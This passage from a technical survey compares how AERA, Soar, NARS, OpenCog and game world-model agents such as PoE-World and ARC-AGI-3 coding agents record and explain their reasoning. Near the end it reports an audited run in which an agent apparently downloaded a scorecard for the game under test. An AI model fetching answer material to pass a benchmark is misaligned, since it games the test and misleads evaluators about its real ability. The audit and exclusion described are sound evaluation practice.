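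They also suggest using the graph for "what if" questions. A person would insert an imaginary attack, such as one by a second snake, and the system would work out a new plan and explanation. They expect this to be easy to add but do not demonstrate it.

### Conflicting goals

According to the same paper, AERA's existing planner does not handle conflicting goals or competing ways to achieve them. This is surprising because the 2013 account of AERA describes a procedure for both, based on simulation. Rörbeck's thesis also describes AERA creating several simulated branches and selecting the most promising one.

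Eberding and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may be referring only to OpenAERA, the current implementation, which could lack parts of the 2013 design. They add that AERA already uses confidence to choose sequences of actions that are more likely to reach a sub-goal. Anyone inspecting a trace would need to know which version produced it. If a trace from the current system shows no conflict between two goals, the planner may simply not have checked for one.

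Argument graphs are meant to fill this gap by treating a conflict between goals as an attack. In the lamp room, the conflict between having light and keeping the meter still would become an attack on the plan to use the mains switch. The system has no counterattack, so only the battery-lamp plan would survive, and the graph would record why the system rejected the switch.

But if the room has no battery lamp, every plan for light has an unanswered attack, and the definition of a valid plan gives no way to decide whether light is worth making the meter turn. The 2013 procedure could decide this by comparing expected values. In the 2024 proposal, goals have no built-in importance, and the system has to work out which matters more by reasoning about higher goals, but the paper gives no formula or worked example for this. An agent dying of thirst might reasonably walk past a shape that could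 be a snake, but a rule that requires an answer to every attack would not allow it.

### What the developers have built

At a conference in Hagen in September 2024, Thompson and Thórisson presented an extension of the argument software that handles unknown values. This was apparently one of the demonstrations, which came with two-page abstracts (Reed, Thimm and Rienstra, 2024). The original software, abagraph, could work only with fully specified statements, such as "hand h is at position 25 between 400 and 500 milliseconds", but a robot usually needs to reason about a distance before it knows its value.

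The demonstration uses the example of moving a hand to position 35. The Visualizer can display the graph when the program has found only some of the values, so a person can see the order in which it fills them in.

This example has a plan but no attack on it. The snake example has both, but Eberding and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't report running it. They also don't describe a component that would turn a graph into English sentences like the agent's answers about the shape and the stone.

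An argument graph faithfully explains AERA's choice of action if AERA used the graph to make that choice. But if the planner chooses an action and the argument software, abagraph, separately constructs an argument for the same goal, the graph may give a good reason that played no part in AERA's decision. In 2024 the developers were still integrating abagraph with the planner.

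## How Soar, NARS and OpenCog record the origin of a conclusion

Other designs besides AERA keep their knowledge in readable statements and can show which ones they used. In a thesis, Rörbeck compared AERA with Soar, LIDA and NARS, requiring a self-explaining system to handle causal knowledge, inspect and revise what it knows, estimate its confidence, and reason. LIDA, which follows theories of human cognition closely, was too complex for the thesis and put little emphasis on self-inspection. Soar fell short because of how it learns from reward. That left AERA and NARS for closer analysis. Rörbeck assessed Soar briefly and from its design, and Soar's manual supports only part of the assessment.

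### Impasses and substates in Soar

Programmers have used Soar since the 1980s to build agents for robots, computer games and large simulations. Its rules run only forward, whenever their conditions match the contents of working memory, and no single rule determines what the agent does. As Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), some rules propose steps, called operators, and others add preferences among them. A fixed procedure then picks one. For example, when an agent is building a tower of blocks, one rule might propose moving each clear block to the table, and another might reject the move for blocks already in the tower.

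Soar gets its sub-goals from being stuck, not from running rules backward. It reaches an impasse when:

- no rule proposes an operator;
- several operators are available and the preferences do not settle which to use;
- the agent has chosen an operator, but no rule can carry it out at once.

Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace where the agent can reason about the problem with all its usual rules. Suppose a robot has to reach another room and cannot choose between two doors. In the substate, it can use its internal models of the moves to predict where each door would take it, and prefer the one that brings it closer to that room. Once this settles the choice, Soar closes the substate and deletes everything in it except the result.

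The reasoning would be lost at this point, and the robot would have to repeat it at the next pair of doors. To avoid this, Soar can compile the reasoning into a new rule, called a chunk. It works backward from the result:

1. It takes the rule that produced the result and looks up what matched each of its conditions.
2. If the matching item existed outside the substate, it becomes a condition of the chunk.
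3. If a rule created the item inside the substate, Soar goes back to that rule and repeats the search.
4. When nothing is left to trace, the result becomes the action of the chunk.

The next time these conditions hold, the agent gets the answer in a single step.

This search needs a record of every rule that ran. Soar calls each entry an instantiation, and it serves much the same purpose as AERA's instantiated model. Older versions of Soar recorded only the specific values that had matched, so the chunks were very narrow. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar manual, describes an arithmetic agent with an old chunk that applied only to the last column of subtractions like 500 − 7, with exactly those digits. Newer versions also record which parts of each rule were variables and what limits the rule placed on them. With this added information, the same agent learns 8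 chunks instead of 1,263.

### What the explain command displays

Soar's *explain* command lets a user browse the reasoning behind a chunk. Its manual page uses the example of an agent with a robot gripper that has learned a chunk with fourteen conditions. In effect, the chunk makes the agent move the gripper above a block if the agent has chosen to pick up that block, the block is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else.

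The display shows that the chunk summarises five rule firings, numbered 27 to 31. In firing 30, a rule proposed moving the gripper above the block, and in firing 31 another rule sent the command. The user can open either one. Beside each condition of firing 30, the display shows which earlier firing created the matching item, or that the item came from outside the substate. The condition that specifies the wanted block traces back to firing 29, while the gripper's position came from outside. The user can also switch from variables to the actual objects to see that the block was B3 and the gripper was G2.

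For rules that come from chunking, Soar can explain why the system has the rule more fully than MYCIN could. TEIRESIAS asked the expert to type in a reason for each new rule, whereas Soar derives the reason from its own records. But the developer has to turn on both chunking and the recording of explanations in advance, since both are off by default. Even with chunking off, Soar builds a temporary rule for each result of a substate, and the explain command can record how it did so if it is set to.

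The record also covers only what contributed to the chunk. In the gripper example, Soar traced back through five firings and skipped six, and the display does not list what those six did. There is not yet a working version of another command, meant to explain the limits that earlier reasoning placed on the chunk's variables. According to the manual, the newer form of chunking has made it far more difficult to understand how a rule came about, and a diagram of the firings is the easiest place to start.

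Soar's episodic memory provides a second kind of record by storing a snapshot of the agent's main workspace after every decision. Laird notes that a sequence of these episodes can help reconstruct and debug a course of action. The snapshots leave out the substates, so they can show that the robot chose the left-hand door but not the comparison that led to the choice.

### A summary of reasoning, not a cause

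AERA's rules are guesses based on observed events, while a Soar chunk summarises steps that the agent has already reasoned through. If the robot's internal model wrongly shows the left-hand door leading to the kitchen, the chunk will send the robot through that door, and the explain command will give a complete and accurate account of how the agent reached the wrong rule.

Soar's manual defines a chunk as correct if the agent, prevented from using it, would go through the same reasoning again and reach the same result. The definition does not refer to the outside world. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* compares chunking with a method that learns a general concept from a single example and a theory of why it is an example. One example is enough because the theory supplies most of the information needed to generalize, so an error in the theory passes into whatever the system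 learns.

Chunks formed from recalled episodes are a partial exception. An agent can predict the effect of an action by recalling what happened on earlier occasions, and Laird counts a chunk formed this way as learning a model of the world. The provenance of such a chunk does reach back to observation, but the record is weakest at the recall step. Soar's chunking mechanism has no access to the reasons the memory system returned one episode and not another. If the agent recalls the episode directly into the substate, the episode also does not become a condition of the chunk, so the chunk may apply where the remembered case does not.

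### When a chunk is too general

The manual describes several other ways a chunk can omit something that mattered. The easiest to understand involves a missing item. Suppose one rule marks a doorway as blocked if there is an obstacle in it, and another proposes going through any doorway without that mark. Both work inside a substate. If the doorway is clear when the robot learns the chunk, no rule creates a mark, so Soar has nothing to trace back from and the chunk has no condition about obstacles. The next time, the robot will propose going through the doorway even if there is a chair in it.

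Soar can reject chunks whose reasoning tested for something missing from the substate, but by default it accepts them. Leaving the condition out of the chunk is harmless in many agents, and in some, these tests are so common that rejecting the chunks would prevent all learning. The statistics for each chunk show whether its reasoning included such a test, so a user can tell when to look for a lost condition.

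Preferences can cause a similar loss. A programmer may mark one operator as the worst, so that the agent tries it only after all others have failed. If it succeeds, that may depend on the earlier failures, but the chunk will not include them. A Soar setting adds the reasons for choosing an operator to the chunk's conditions, but it is also off by default, because it slows the system down and not every agent needs it.

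### What reward leaves behind

Rörbeck thought it would be easy to link a Soar agent's actions to its rules, but quite difficult to trace how the rules arose and came to favour certain actions, because reinforcement learning "leaves little of use for explanations". Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow them. Rörbeck was too pessimistic about tracing the origin of rules that come from chunking, since Soar's explain command traces exactly how they arose.

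The second half is closer to the truth. In Soar, reinforcement learning changes one number in a special kind of rule, which assigns a value to an operator in a given situation. The conditions stay readable. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* works through an update in which two such rules give an operator the values 2.3 and −1, a total of 1.3. The agent carries out the operator, receives a reward of 1, and then chooses a next operator with a value of 0.5. With Soar's default settings, the change is

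0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045,

where 0.3 is the learning rate and 0.9 discounts the value of the next step. Soar divides the change equally, so the first rule's value becomes 2.3225 and the second's −0.9775.

Nobody could work out from the number 2.3225 which rewards had produced it, though this is sometimes possible after a single update. In a tutorial exercise, Soar prints a rule for moving left that it has updated once, with a value of −0.3. At the default learning rate, a rule that started at zero would get this value from one reward of −1. After twenty more runs, the value is a blend of many rewards.

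Soar can record data that would help give a better explanation. According to the reference page for its *rl* command, the program can log every change of value to a file, and can record the operators it considered along with the probability of choosing each one. Both options are off by default. With them on, a reader could find out when the agent came to prefer moving right, but not why moving right brings more reward. Since Soar often picks partly at random, the values alone also do not determine a particular choice.

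Soar does not keep a chunk, the other kind of record, if a choice inside the substate depended on these learned numbers or on chance, because the same situation could lead to a different result next time. Soar uses the numbers only when the agent's other preferences have not decided the choice, so a programmer can write a rule that always rejects a collision, and reward will never override it. Rörbeck's objection applies to decisions that depend on learned values, which may be a few of an agent's decisions or nearly all of them.

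### NARS and rules learned from experience

Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for conditions in which a system never has enough knowledge or time. It treats every belief as open to revision, including those that a programmer supplies. Its language, Narsese, can express that one thing is a kind of another, as in "a robin is a bird", and also that one event leads to a later one. The statements that matter most for action have the form

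(condition, then operation) leads to result.

*DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) shows an engine learning a causal rule. The engine, DriftNARS, is a version of OpenNARS for Applications, a NARS program built for real-time use. Brady's script reports twice that the agent sees food, grabs, and then has food. From these reports, the engine forms the rule that seeing food and then grabbing leads to having food. When the script next reports food and sets "have food" as a goal, the engine carries out the grab.

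Like an AERA rule, this statement works in both directions. If the condition holds and the operation takes place, NARS predicts the result. *A Brain-Inspired Sequence Learning Model based on a Logic* (2023) uses the same logic to predict the next event in a sequence. If the result is a goal, NARS looks for a rule that leads to it, and an unmet condition can become a sub-goal. In another of Brady's examples, the goal is to be inside a house. Under one rule, having a key and unlocking the door leads to being inside. Under another, seeing a key and picking it up leads to having it. The engine picks up the key, then unlocks the door. Brady supplied both rules, and warns that longer chains may fail if the engine runs out of reasoning cycles or gives a needed concept too low a priority.

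A person can also ask NARS a question, such as "what leads to light?", and it will search for a statement that fits. The answer is a general rule, so it may not give the cause of the light in the room at that moment. AERA instead starts from a particular fact, such as an observation of light. According to Rörbeck, it can trace this fact back through its rules to possible causes and eventually select the most important one.

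### Frequency and confidence

Each belief in NARS has two numbers. If w is the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ the part of it that is positive, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency measures how often the statement has held, and confidence how much evidence there is. Multiplying the two, with k = 1, gives w⁺ / (w + 1), which is exactly AERA's formula for reliability. AERA therefore merges two things that NARS keeps apart:

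| Rule's history | AERA reliability | NARS frequency | NARS confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| right 1 time out of 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| right 5 times out of 9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.9 |

These two rules look equally good in AERA. In NARS, a reader can see that the first is promising but almost untested, while the second has been tested enough to show that it is mediocre.

The numbers also show how NARS reached a conclusion. Brady gives the engine two beliefs, that a robin is a bird and that a bird is an animal, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. By deduction, a robin is an animal, with frequency 1 and confidence

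0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Abduction gives a much weaker result. Suppose NARS believes that current leads to light and observes light, both with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It can conclude that there was current, but NARS treats the product 0.81 only as an amount of evidence, less than one full observation. The confidence is

0.81 / (0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.45.

AERA gives an assumed cause the same likelihood as a sub-goal, whereas NARS rates the assumed cause lower because light can have other causes.

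NARS can also combine clues, which AERA's formula for assumptions does not allow. If the electricity meter is turning as well, this gives a second abductive conclusion that there is current, again with 0.81 units of evidence. Provided the two conclusions rest on separate observations, NARS adds the evidence:

(0.81 + 0.81) / (0.81 + 0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.62.

Abduction can still favour the wrong cause, despite its lower confidence. In the earlier lamp example, it would rank the more reliable battery lamp slightly above the mains lamp, although the mains lamp had supplied the light on 8 of 13 occasions. Wang's logic can avoid this because it also has a retrospective implication, from a later event to an earlier one. If NARS has learned directly how often current came before light, the retrospective statement for the mains lamp has a frequency of 8/13, or 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the battery lamp.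 However, Brady's language has a keyword only for the predictive form.

To decide whether to act, DriftNARS reduces both numbers to one, the expectation:

expectation = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5.

The expectation is 0.5 when there is no evidence, and about 0.91 when the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 0.81. The engine carries out an operation only if the expectation is above a threshold the programmer can set.

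### The evidence record and its limits

When DriftNARS answers that a robin is an animal, it prints "Stamp=[2,1]" next to the two numbers. The stamp lists the inputs the belief rests on, in this case the first and second statements that Brady entered. Every conclusion inherits the stamps of its premises.

The stamp mainly keeps NARS from counting the same evidence twice. Before adding up the evidence for current from the lamp and from the meter, the system checks that the two stamps share no input. Without this check, it could derive a belief in two ways from one observation and become more confident each time.

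Beliefs come to depend on more inputs as reasoning continues, but memory is limited, so NARS programs cap the length of the stamp. Suppose the cap is four entries, and NARS combines a belief based on inputs 1 to 4 with another based on inputs 5 to 8. The new belief depends on all eight inputs, but its stamp can list only four, say 1, 5, 2 and 6. If NARS later combines this belief with one based on input 3, it finds no overlap and counts input 3 a second time, which raises the confidence without new evidence.

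A person reading the stamp has a related problem, because inputs 3, 4, 7 and 8 have disappeared from it and nothing shows that they ever mattered. Even a complete stamp lists only inputs, so "[2,1]" does not show that the engine used deduction or which intermediate conclusions it reached. AERA's linked records are better for tracing these steps.

A programmer can recover some of what is missing, but has to set up the recording. DriftNARS can notify an outside program whenever it derives or revises a belief. When it decides to act, it can report the rule it used, the condition that held and the expectation. Saving these messages would produce something close to AERA's trace.

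Narsese relies heavily on punctuation, and Brady wrote DriftScript to replace much of it with English words. Across 15 sample programs, DriftScript cut the number of distinct symbols from 20 to 8 but made the programs about two-thirds longer. Brady notes that these counts do not measure how hard the code is to understand, and the paper includes no test with readers.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates text into a Narsese program, runs it in OpenNARS for Applications for 20 cycles, and then poses the question. The engine's output determines the final answer. In such a pipeline, a stamp can lead back to the translated statements but not to the original sentences, so the record of the reasoning won't show whether the translation changed their meaning.

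### Does a NARS statement describe a cause?

Although Wang co-advised Rörbeck's thesis, it concludes that a Narsese statement "is not necessarily causal". For example, reasoning backward from "bird" to "robin" does not explain what made the robin a bird. According to Rörbeck, NARS can give a causal explanation only if a statement links two events in time and the first event actually causes the second. AERA's rules, by contrast, always run from a supposed cause to an effect and keep background conditions separate.

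*Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) raises a related doubt about the logic itself. "If one likes pasta, one likes spaghetti" holds because spaghetti is a kind of pasta, whereas "If the wind blows, the tree shakes" describes a physical effect. According to the paper, it is far from obvious that one symbol for "if … then" can represent both.

In Wang's view, causation does not need a separate symbol. Wang and Hammer (2015) approach it through prediction, which they describe as a central function of intelligence and which people often regard as either temporal or causal inference. *Prediction and Explanation*, a set of course notes from Temple University, where Wang teaches, calls causal notions "domain-specific, multi-strategy, and 'current best'". On this view, there is no single causal relation to build into a logic. A system learns what to count as a cause in a domain such as medicine or mechanics,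 and may later revise that judgment. Accordingly, the basic temporal relations in Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* are just "before–after" and "when".

This is consistent, but it means that a temporal statement alone shows very little about what causes what. Another set of notes, Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists NARS's way of learning such statements next to classical conditioning, in which a dog learns to expect food when a bell rings. The bell predicts the food but does not cause it. Similarly, NARS could observe the electricity meter starting to turn just before the lamp lights, and learn with high confidence that one leads to the other.

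But AERA could make the same mistake, because writing the meter on the "cause" side of a rule does not make it a cause. Rörbeck's contrast is therefore partly a difference in labels. In either system, evidence from intervention would support a causal reading. NARS's "condition, then operation" form is better suited to recording such evidence than a plain sequence of events, because it separates what the system did from the circumstances in which it acted. This separation also answers much of Rörbeck's point about background conditions. If NARS has flipped the switch many times and light has followed, the switch rule has support from intervention that the meter rule lacks.

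The form alone does not guarantee this, though. In Brady's food example, the script simply reported that a grab had taken place. The resulting rule looks the same as one the engine had tested by its own actions, and a reader cannot distinguish the two from the truth values or a list of input numbers without looking up the inputs themselves.

### ROCCA and OpenCog's two chainers

OpenCog is an open-source project to build general-purpose AI from several cooperating methods. In 2023 Nil Geisweiller and Hedra Yusuf used it to build ROCCA, the Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent, which they tested in a Minecraft environment. ROCCA searches its memory of past observations and actions for rules of the form "in this context, this action leads to this goal", which closely resemble those of NARS.

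OpenCog's forward and backward chainers apply the rules of a logic, and treat the rules ROCCA learns as statements to reason about. The forward chainer combines known statements into new ones. For example, it could join a rule for getting a key to a rule for opening a door, producing a two-step plan. The backward chainer starts from a statement whose truth is in question, such as "in this context, this action leads to the goal", and searches for evidence and inference steps that would determine how far to trust it. A record of that search would show why the agent trusts a rule. AERA's backward chaining takes the reliability of its rules as given, and its trace shows which ones it used to reach a goal.

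The logic, Probabilistic Logic Networks or PLN, gives each statement a strength and a confidence, much as NARS does. The main difference is that PLN also uses term probabilities, estimates of how common each thing is in general. With these it can turn a rule round. Suppose that in 100 observations there was current 9 times and light 13 times, and light accompanied the current in 8 of the 9 cases. The probability that there is current, given light, is then

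(8/9 × 0.09) / 0.13 ≈ 0.62,

the same 8 out of 13 that NARS would have to learn as a separate statement. NARS does without term probabilities because a system with little experience may have no good basis for them. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) finds, as its title indicates, that the choice often matters little when these probabilities are very uncertain. It matters more in a case like the lamp room, where the system has kept count.

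OpenCog's developers have since turned to a successor, Hyperon, which has its own programming language, MeTTa. According to Goertzel's *ActPC-Chem* (December 2024), Hyperon was to run a cognitive architecture called PRIMUS, but large parts of PRIMUS were only partially specified, and there was no single clear best place to start building it. Goertzel proposed starting with a large population of small rules that rewrite one another, and named AERA as probably the closest thing so far to a scalable version of this idea. PLN and AIRIS, a separate learner of causal rules, would then work on top of this population.

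The origin of a conclusion would be harder to record in such a system than in ROCCA, because the rules that produced it might have rewritten each other many times since. Goertzel calls the paper exploratory and speculative, and illustrates the proposal with thought experiments about a robot bug.

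## Causal rules learned for games, from Schema Networks to program code

Video games are good for testing learned causal rules because researchers can rearrange a level without changing its mechanics and see whether rules learned on the old level still work. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. They took the word "schema" from Drescher, whose program inspired their design.

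### Schema Networks and Breakout

A schema is a causal rule that lists conditions at one moment and predicts one effect at the next, such as an object's new position or a reward. All the conditions must hold for the schema to apply. When several schemas predict the same effect, any one of them is enough:

effect = (all conditions of schema 1) OR (all conditions of schema 2) OR …

The program learns schemas one at a time from recorded play and prefers those with few conditions. Each new schema must account for cases that the earlier ones missed, and must never predict the effect when it did not occur. This last requirement works only if the same situation always has the same result. AERA, by contrast, keeps a rule that sometimes fails but assigns it a lower reliability.

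Schema Networks plan in both directions:

1. A forward pass marks everything that might happen within a fixed number of steps.
2. The planner picks the earliest reward among the marked events.
3. It works backward from that reward through the schemas until it has a consistent set of actions, trying other causes when it reaches a dead end.
4. If this fails, it tries the next reward. Once it has a plan, it looks for a way to avoid as many penalties as possible without losing the reward.

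The backward search is necessary because the forward pass can mark a reward as reachable when it isn't. If an object could move to either of two places, the pass marks both as possible, and may then mark a reward that requires the object to be in both at once.

Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C, a neural network that learns by trial and error. Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout, and A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game. Both then played variants without further training. The table gives their average scores. In these runs, A3C received information about the objects as well as the image.

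| Variant | A3C | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|
| paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| wall in the middle of the screen | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| three balls and no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The comparison favoured A3C in one respect, because its figures average only the best two of five training attempts, while the figures for Schema Networks average all five.

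Another test examined whether the systems had learned what causes a reward. Hitting a brick earned a point if it was one of six colours and lost a point if it was one of two others. During training, the penalty bricks appeared in random places, so a brick's position did not reveal its colour. In the test, all the penalty bricks were on one side. Schema Networks aimed for the other side and scored 5.8 on average, against 1.6 for A3C. Scores varied widely for both systems, so this result is less decisive than those in the table.

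Schema Networks needed a vision system to supply the objects and label their parts, because it did not learn from the raw image. The paddle alone had 30 labels, and the program had to work out which labels mattered.

### A language model as the author of the rules

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) used a language model to write the rules as a Python program. The program computes the next state of the game and the reward from the current state and an action. If the program contradicts what the agent has observed, the language model revises it. A planner tries out actions in the program before the agent takes them in the game.

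The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes WorldCoder, whose language model builds a simulation, from systems in which the language model itself acts as the simulation. Running WorldCoder's finished program requires no further calls to the language model.

WorldCoder's program must explain past observations and also be optimistic, meaning that the planner can find a plan in it that leads to a reward. An agent that has never seen a reward therefore still has a plan to try, and if the plan fails, the language model can use the new evidence to revise the program.

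On grid-based games and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than neural networks that learn by trial and error. It did much worse on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs and jumps through a series of rooms. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *PoE-World* that WorldCoder's program for this game had fewer than 100 lines. The program let the player fly around the room and sometimes fire bullets, which is not possible in the game.

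### How PoE-World predicts and plans

PoE-World replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones, each describing one effect. Three of the rules it learned for *Montezuma's Revenge* are, in plain words:

- if the player stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing, the player moves left at speed 1;
- if the player stands on a platform and presses jump, the player moves up at speed 6;
- if the player stands on a platform and jumps to the right, the vertical speeds over the next seven frames are −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9, where negative numbers mean upward.

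To get such rules, the researchers describe a short stretch of play to a language model, GPT-4o, and ask for possible causes of each change. In their sample prompt, a player touching a ladder and an unknown object starts to move upward. The suggested causes include the ladder and, as a separate suggestion, the unknown object. The language model then turns each suggestion into a short program. Like AERA, the system starts with rival guesses about one event and uses later evidence to choose between them.

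Each program gives probabilities for the effect it describes and has a weight, θ. To predict, PoE-World multiplies the programs' probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^θ₁ × P₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

Suppose the conveyor-belt rule gives an 80 per cent chance that the player moves left and a 20 per cent chance that the player stays put. A cruder rule, that a player who presses nothing stays put, gives the opposite odds. If both rules have a weight of 1, each outcome scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the two outcomes are equally likely. If the cruder rule's weight is only 0.1, moving left scores 0.8 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 0.68 and staying put scores 0.2 × 0.8^0.1 ≈ 0.20, so the chance of moving left is about 78 per cent. PoE-World chooses the weights that best fit the recorded play and deletes programs with weights below 0.01.

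The planner starts with a coarse map, because reaching the first reward, a key, takes at least 100 button presses with eight options for each, which is too many combinations to search one press at a time. Each location on the map is defined by what the player is touching, such as a platform, a ladder or the key. The planner runs the rules forward to check whether the player could get from each location to every other one. It then finds the shortest route to the key, such as platform, ladder, lower platform, key, and treats each stop as a sub-goal. To reach a sub-goal, it simulates button presses and favours those that bring the player closer. If the agent cannot get from one stop to the next in the real game, it corrects its rules, removes that link from the map and looks for another route.

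These sub-goals resemble those that backward chaining produces, but PoE-World runs its rules only from cause to effect. It simulates the climb to determine that a ladder leads to a platform.

The PoE-World agent started with a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames, in which the player never reached the key, and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. It collected the key for 100 points on the original level and on a rearranged one with extra ladders and enemies. WorldCoder, with the same planner, scored zero on both. In a separate count, five of nine PoE-World planning attempts succeeded on the original level and four of nine on the rearranged one.

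It lost at Pong by an average of 12 points, while WorldCoder lost by an average of 17. A neural network trained for 20 million steps won by 17 points, but the same method never reached the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

PoE-World also started from a ready-made list of objects. The tool that supplied it made so many errors that the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. The finished rules for *Montezuma's Revenge* fill more than 4,000 lines. A person can check any one rule in about a minute, but finding every rule that affects a jump takes much more work.

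### Rules for a world with chance in it

Both Atari games are fairly predictable. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used a version of Crafter, a survival game with many random events. Their agent had a single life in which to explore, with no goals or rewards. A language model then wrote a rule, with a pre-condition and an effect, for each change the agent had seen. In plain words, one rule is that if the player has a pickaxe and acts on a stone tile ahead, the player gains one stone and the tile turns to grass.

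The rules can contradict each other, as when skeletons stand still under one rule and move at random under another. The system keeps both and fits their weights to the observations, much as PoE-World does, but each rule affects only the predictions it applies to.

Written rules make some mistakes easy to find. The rule for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one of stone, but no crafting table. The researchers' own plans for the game include building a crafting table before making a pickaxe. A person who knows the game can spot the missing condition just by reading the rule.

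Overall accuracy was modest. When Khan and colleagues gave the model the true next state mixed with six to ten false ones, it ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time. Random guessing achieved 8.5 per cent, and PoE-World's weight-fitting method achieved 10.8 per cent. WorldCoder, which models the world as deterministic, never ranked the true state first.

The rules were still good enough to compare plans. The researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks, so the system did not have to find them itself. They then ran both plans forward in the learned model, which correctly predicted every time which would work better. For example, it predicted that making a sword before fighting two zombies works better than fighting them immediately.

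### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, removes much of the help that earlier systems had. Its games show coloured cells on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player receives no instructions, list of objects or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a human baseline, with a maximum of 100. When the benchmark appeared, people could solve the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

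In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write and maintain a Python model of each game. After every change, a checking program replays all the recorded actions in the model and compares each predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell. Another program carries out a plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. The agent scored 58 and completed 15 of the 25 public games.

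Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, concentrated on choosing what to try next. In one game, clicking on a cell changes it to the next colour in a fixed sequence, and on a later level the click also changes the cell above. OPINE-World counts the effects of each action on each type of object. These games involve no chance, so if the same click has different effects, the model must be missing a condition. The system gives each such group of observations a priority for further experiments:

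priority = 1 − (times the most common effect occurred) / (observations + 1).

If nine clicks all had the same effect, the priority is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. If only five of the nine did, it is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The fraction has the same form as AERA's reliability score, but OPINE-World uses it to decide where to experiment.

With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World scored 84, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.5 on its own. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 78, or 58 without the counts. On nine games where removing the counts changed how far the agent got, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the version without counts discovered 449. Both versions wrote rules for nearly all the effects they had observed, so the version without counts did worse mainly because it had not tried enough things.

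Courtis and colleagues also ran WorldCoder and OPINE-World on simpler grid games, using the same language model for both. On a first attempt at a level with a locked door and a key, WorldCoder took about 2.5 times as many actions as necessary, while OPINE-World took almost the minimum. On a harder level, WorldCoder's planner found no plan within 24 hours of computing time.

By October, the agent in *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had reached the maximum score of 100 on the public games, completing every level with 44 per cent of the actions that people needed. The agent writes its rules in an English rulebook and then in code. Before the planner can use the code, the code must reproduce every recorded screen exactly and pass a check by the language model that it matches the rulebook. The language model is an opaque learner and its check could be wrong, so it is safer for a person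 to check the code than the rulebook, which may contain different rules from those the planner runs.

An agent can also do well without a lasting program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents that had to keep a Python model with agents that only had to keep a written description but could still run short scripts. With GPT-5.5 at its highest tested effort, agents with only the description scored 72.5, those with a Python model scored 69.7, and those with a Python model plus repeated simplification and replay checks scored 74.8. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, agents with only the description and agents with the full set of checks both completed every game, scoring 96 and 99. The description-only agents cost less than a third as much to run.

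Both language models were released after the games were public, so their training data may have included the games, and the scores could be lower on unseen ones. Still, a readable program improved performance only slightly here, so a developer who cares only about the score has little reason to use one.

### Readable rules from an opaque proposer

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a clear division between the language model, which writes the code, and the world model, which runs it. A person can read a rule in the code, apply it to any state, follow a simulated plan step by step, and compare each prediction with what happened in the game.

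Whether these steps explain an agent's action depends on how the agent chose it. PoE-World's planner selects button presses by running the rules, so a record of the simulation would faithfully explain its choices. Rodionov's first agent could send moves straight to the game without using the program that tests plans, so the steps may not explain its moves. Rodionov's later comparison included no check of whether the Python model had contributed to a particular move.

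A forward search also records less about purpose than backward chaining does. AERA has one set of guards for each direction, but an ordinary Python function computes only the next state from the current one. The simulation shows what each action should lead to, but it has no sub-goal to explain why the action is in the plan. A person can recover part of the reason by removing the action and rerunning the plan to see where it fails.

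None of this shows why the language model proposed a rule. A PoE-World rule's weight reflects only how well the rule fits the recorded play. The written cause behind each program, such as "touching the ladder makes the player move up", just restates the rule. WorldCoder's code clearly includes bullets, but it doesn't show whether the language model took them from another game or misread the screen.

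OPINE-World keeps the fullest notes, including the observations that support a hypothesis, abandoned explanations and open questions. In a test on five games, the agent needed more actions and more rounds of revision per level without them. The notes come close to recording where a rule came from, but because the language model writes them itself, they show only which evidence it cited. Its training may have suggested the rule before it saw any of that evidence.

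A rule can also come from outside the game. While auditing earlier versions of the test setup, Rodionov found a run in which the agent appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game it was playing. The published results exclude that run, but a rule copied from such a source would pass every replay check and look exactly like one learned from play.

A rule's origin matters little in situations the agent has already met, because replay tests the rule there, but it matters more in new ones. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, every wall an agent has seen is in column 7, and boxes stop there. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both reproduce the whole record. Which rule goes into the program depends on which is more probable under the language model, and the agent can test that choice only by pushing a box towards a wall in another column, or across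 column 7 where there is no wall.

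## What it takes to inspect the reasoning of a language model

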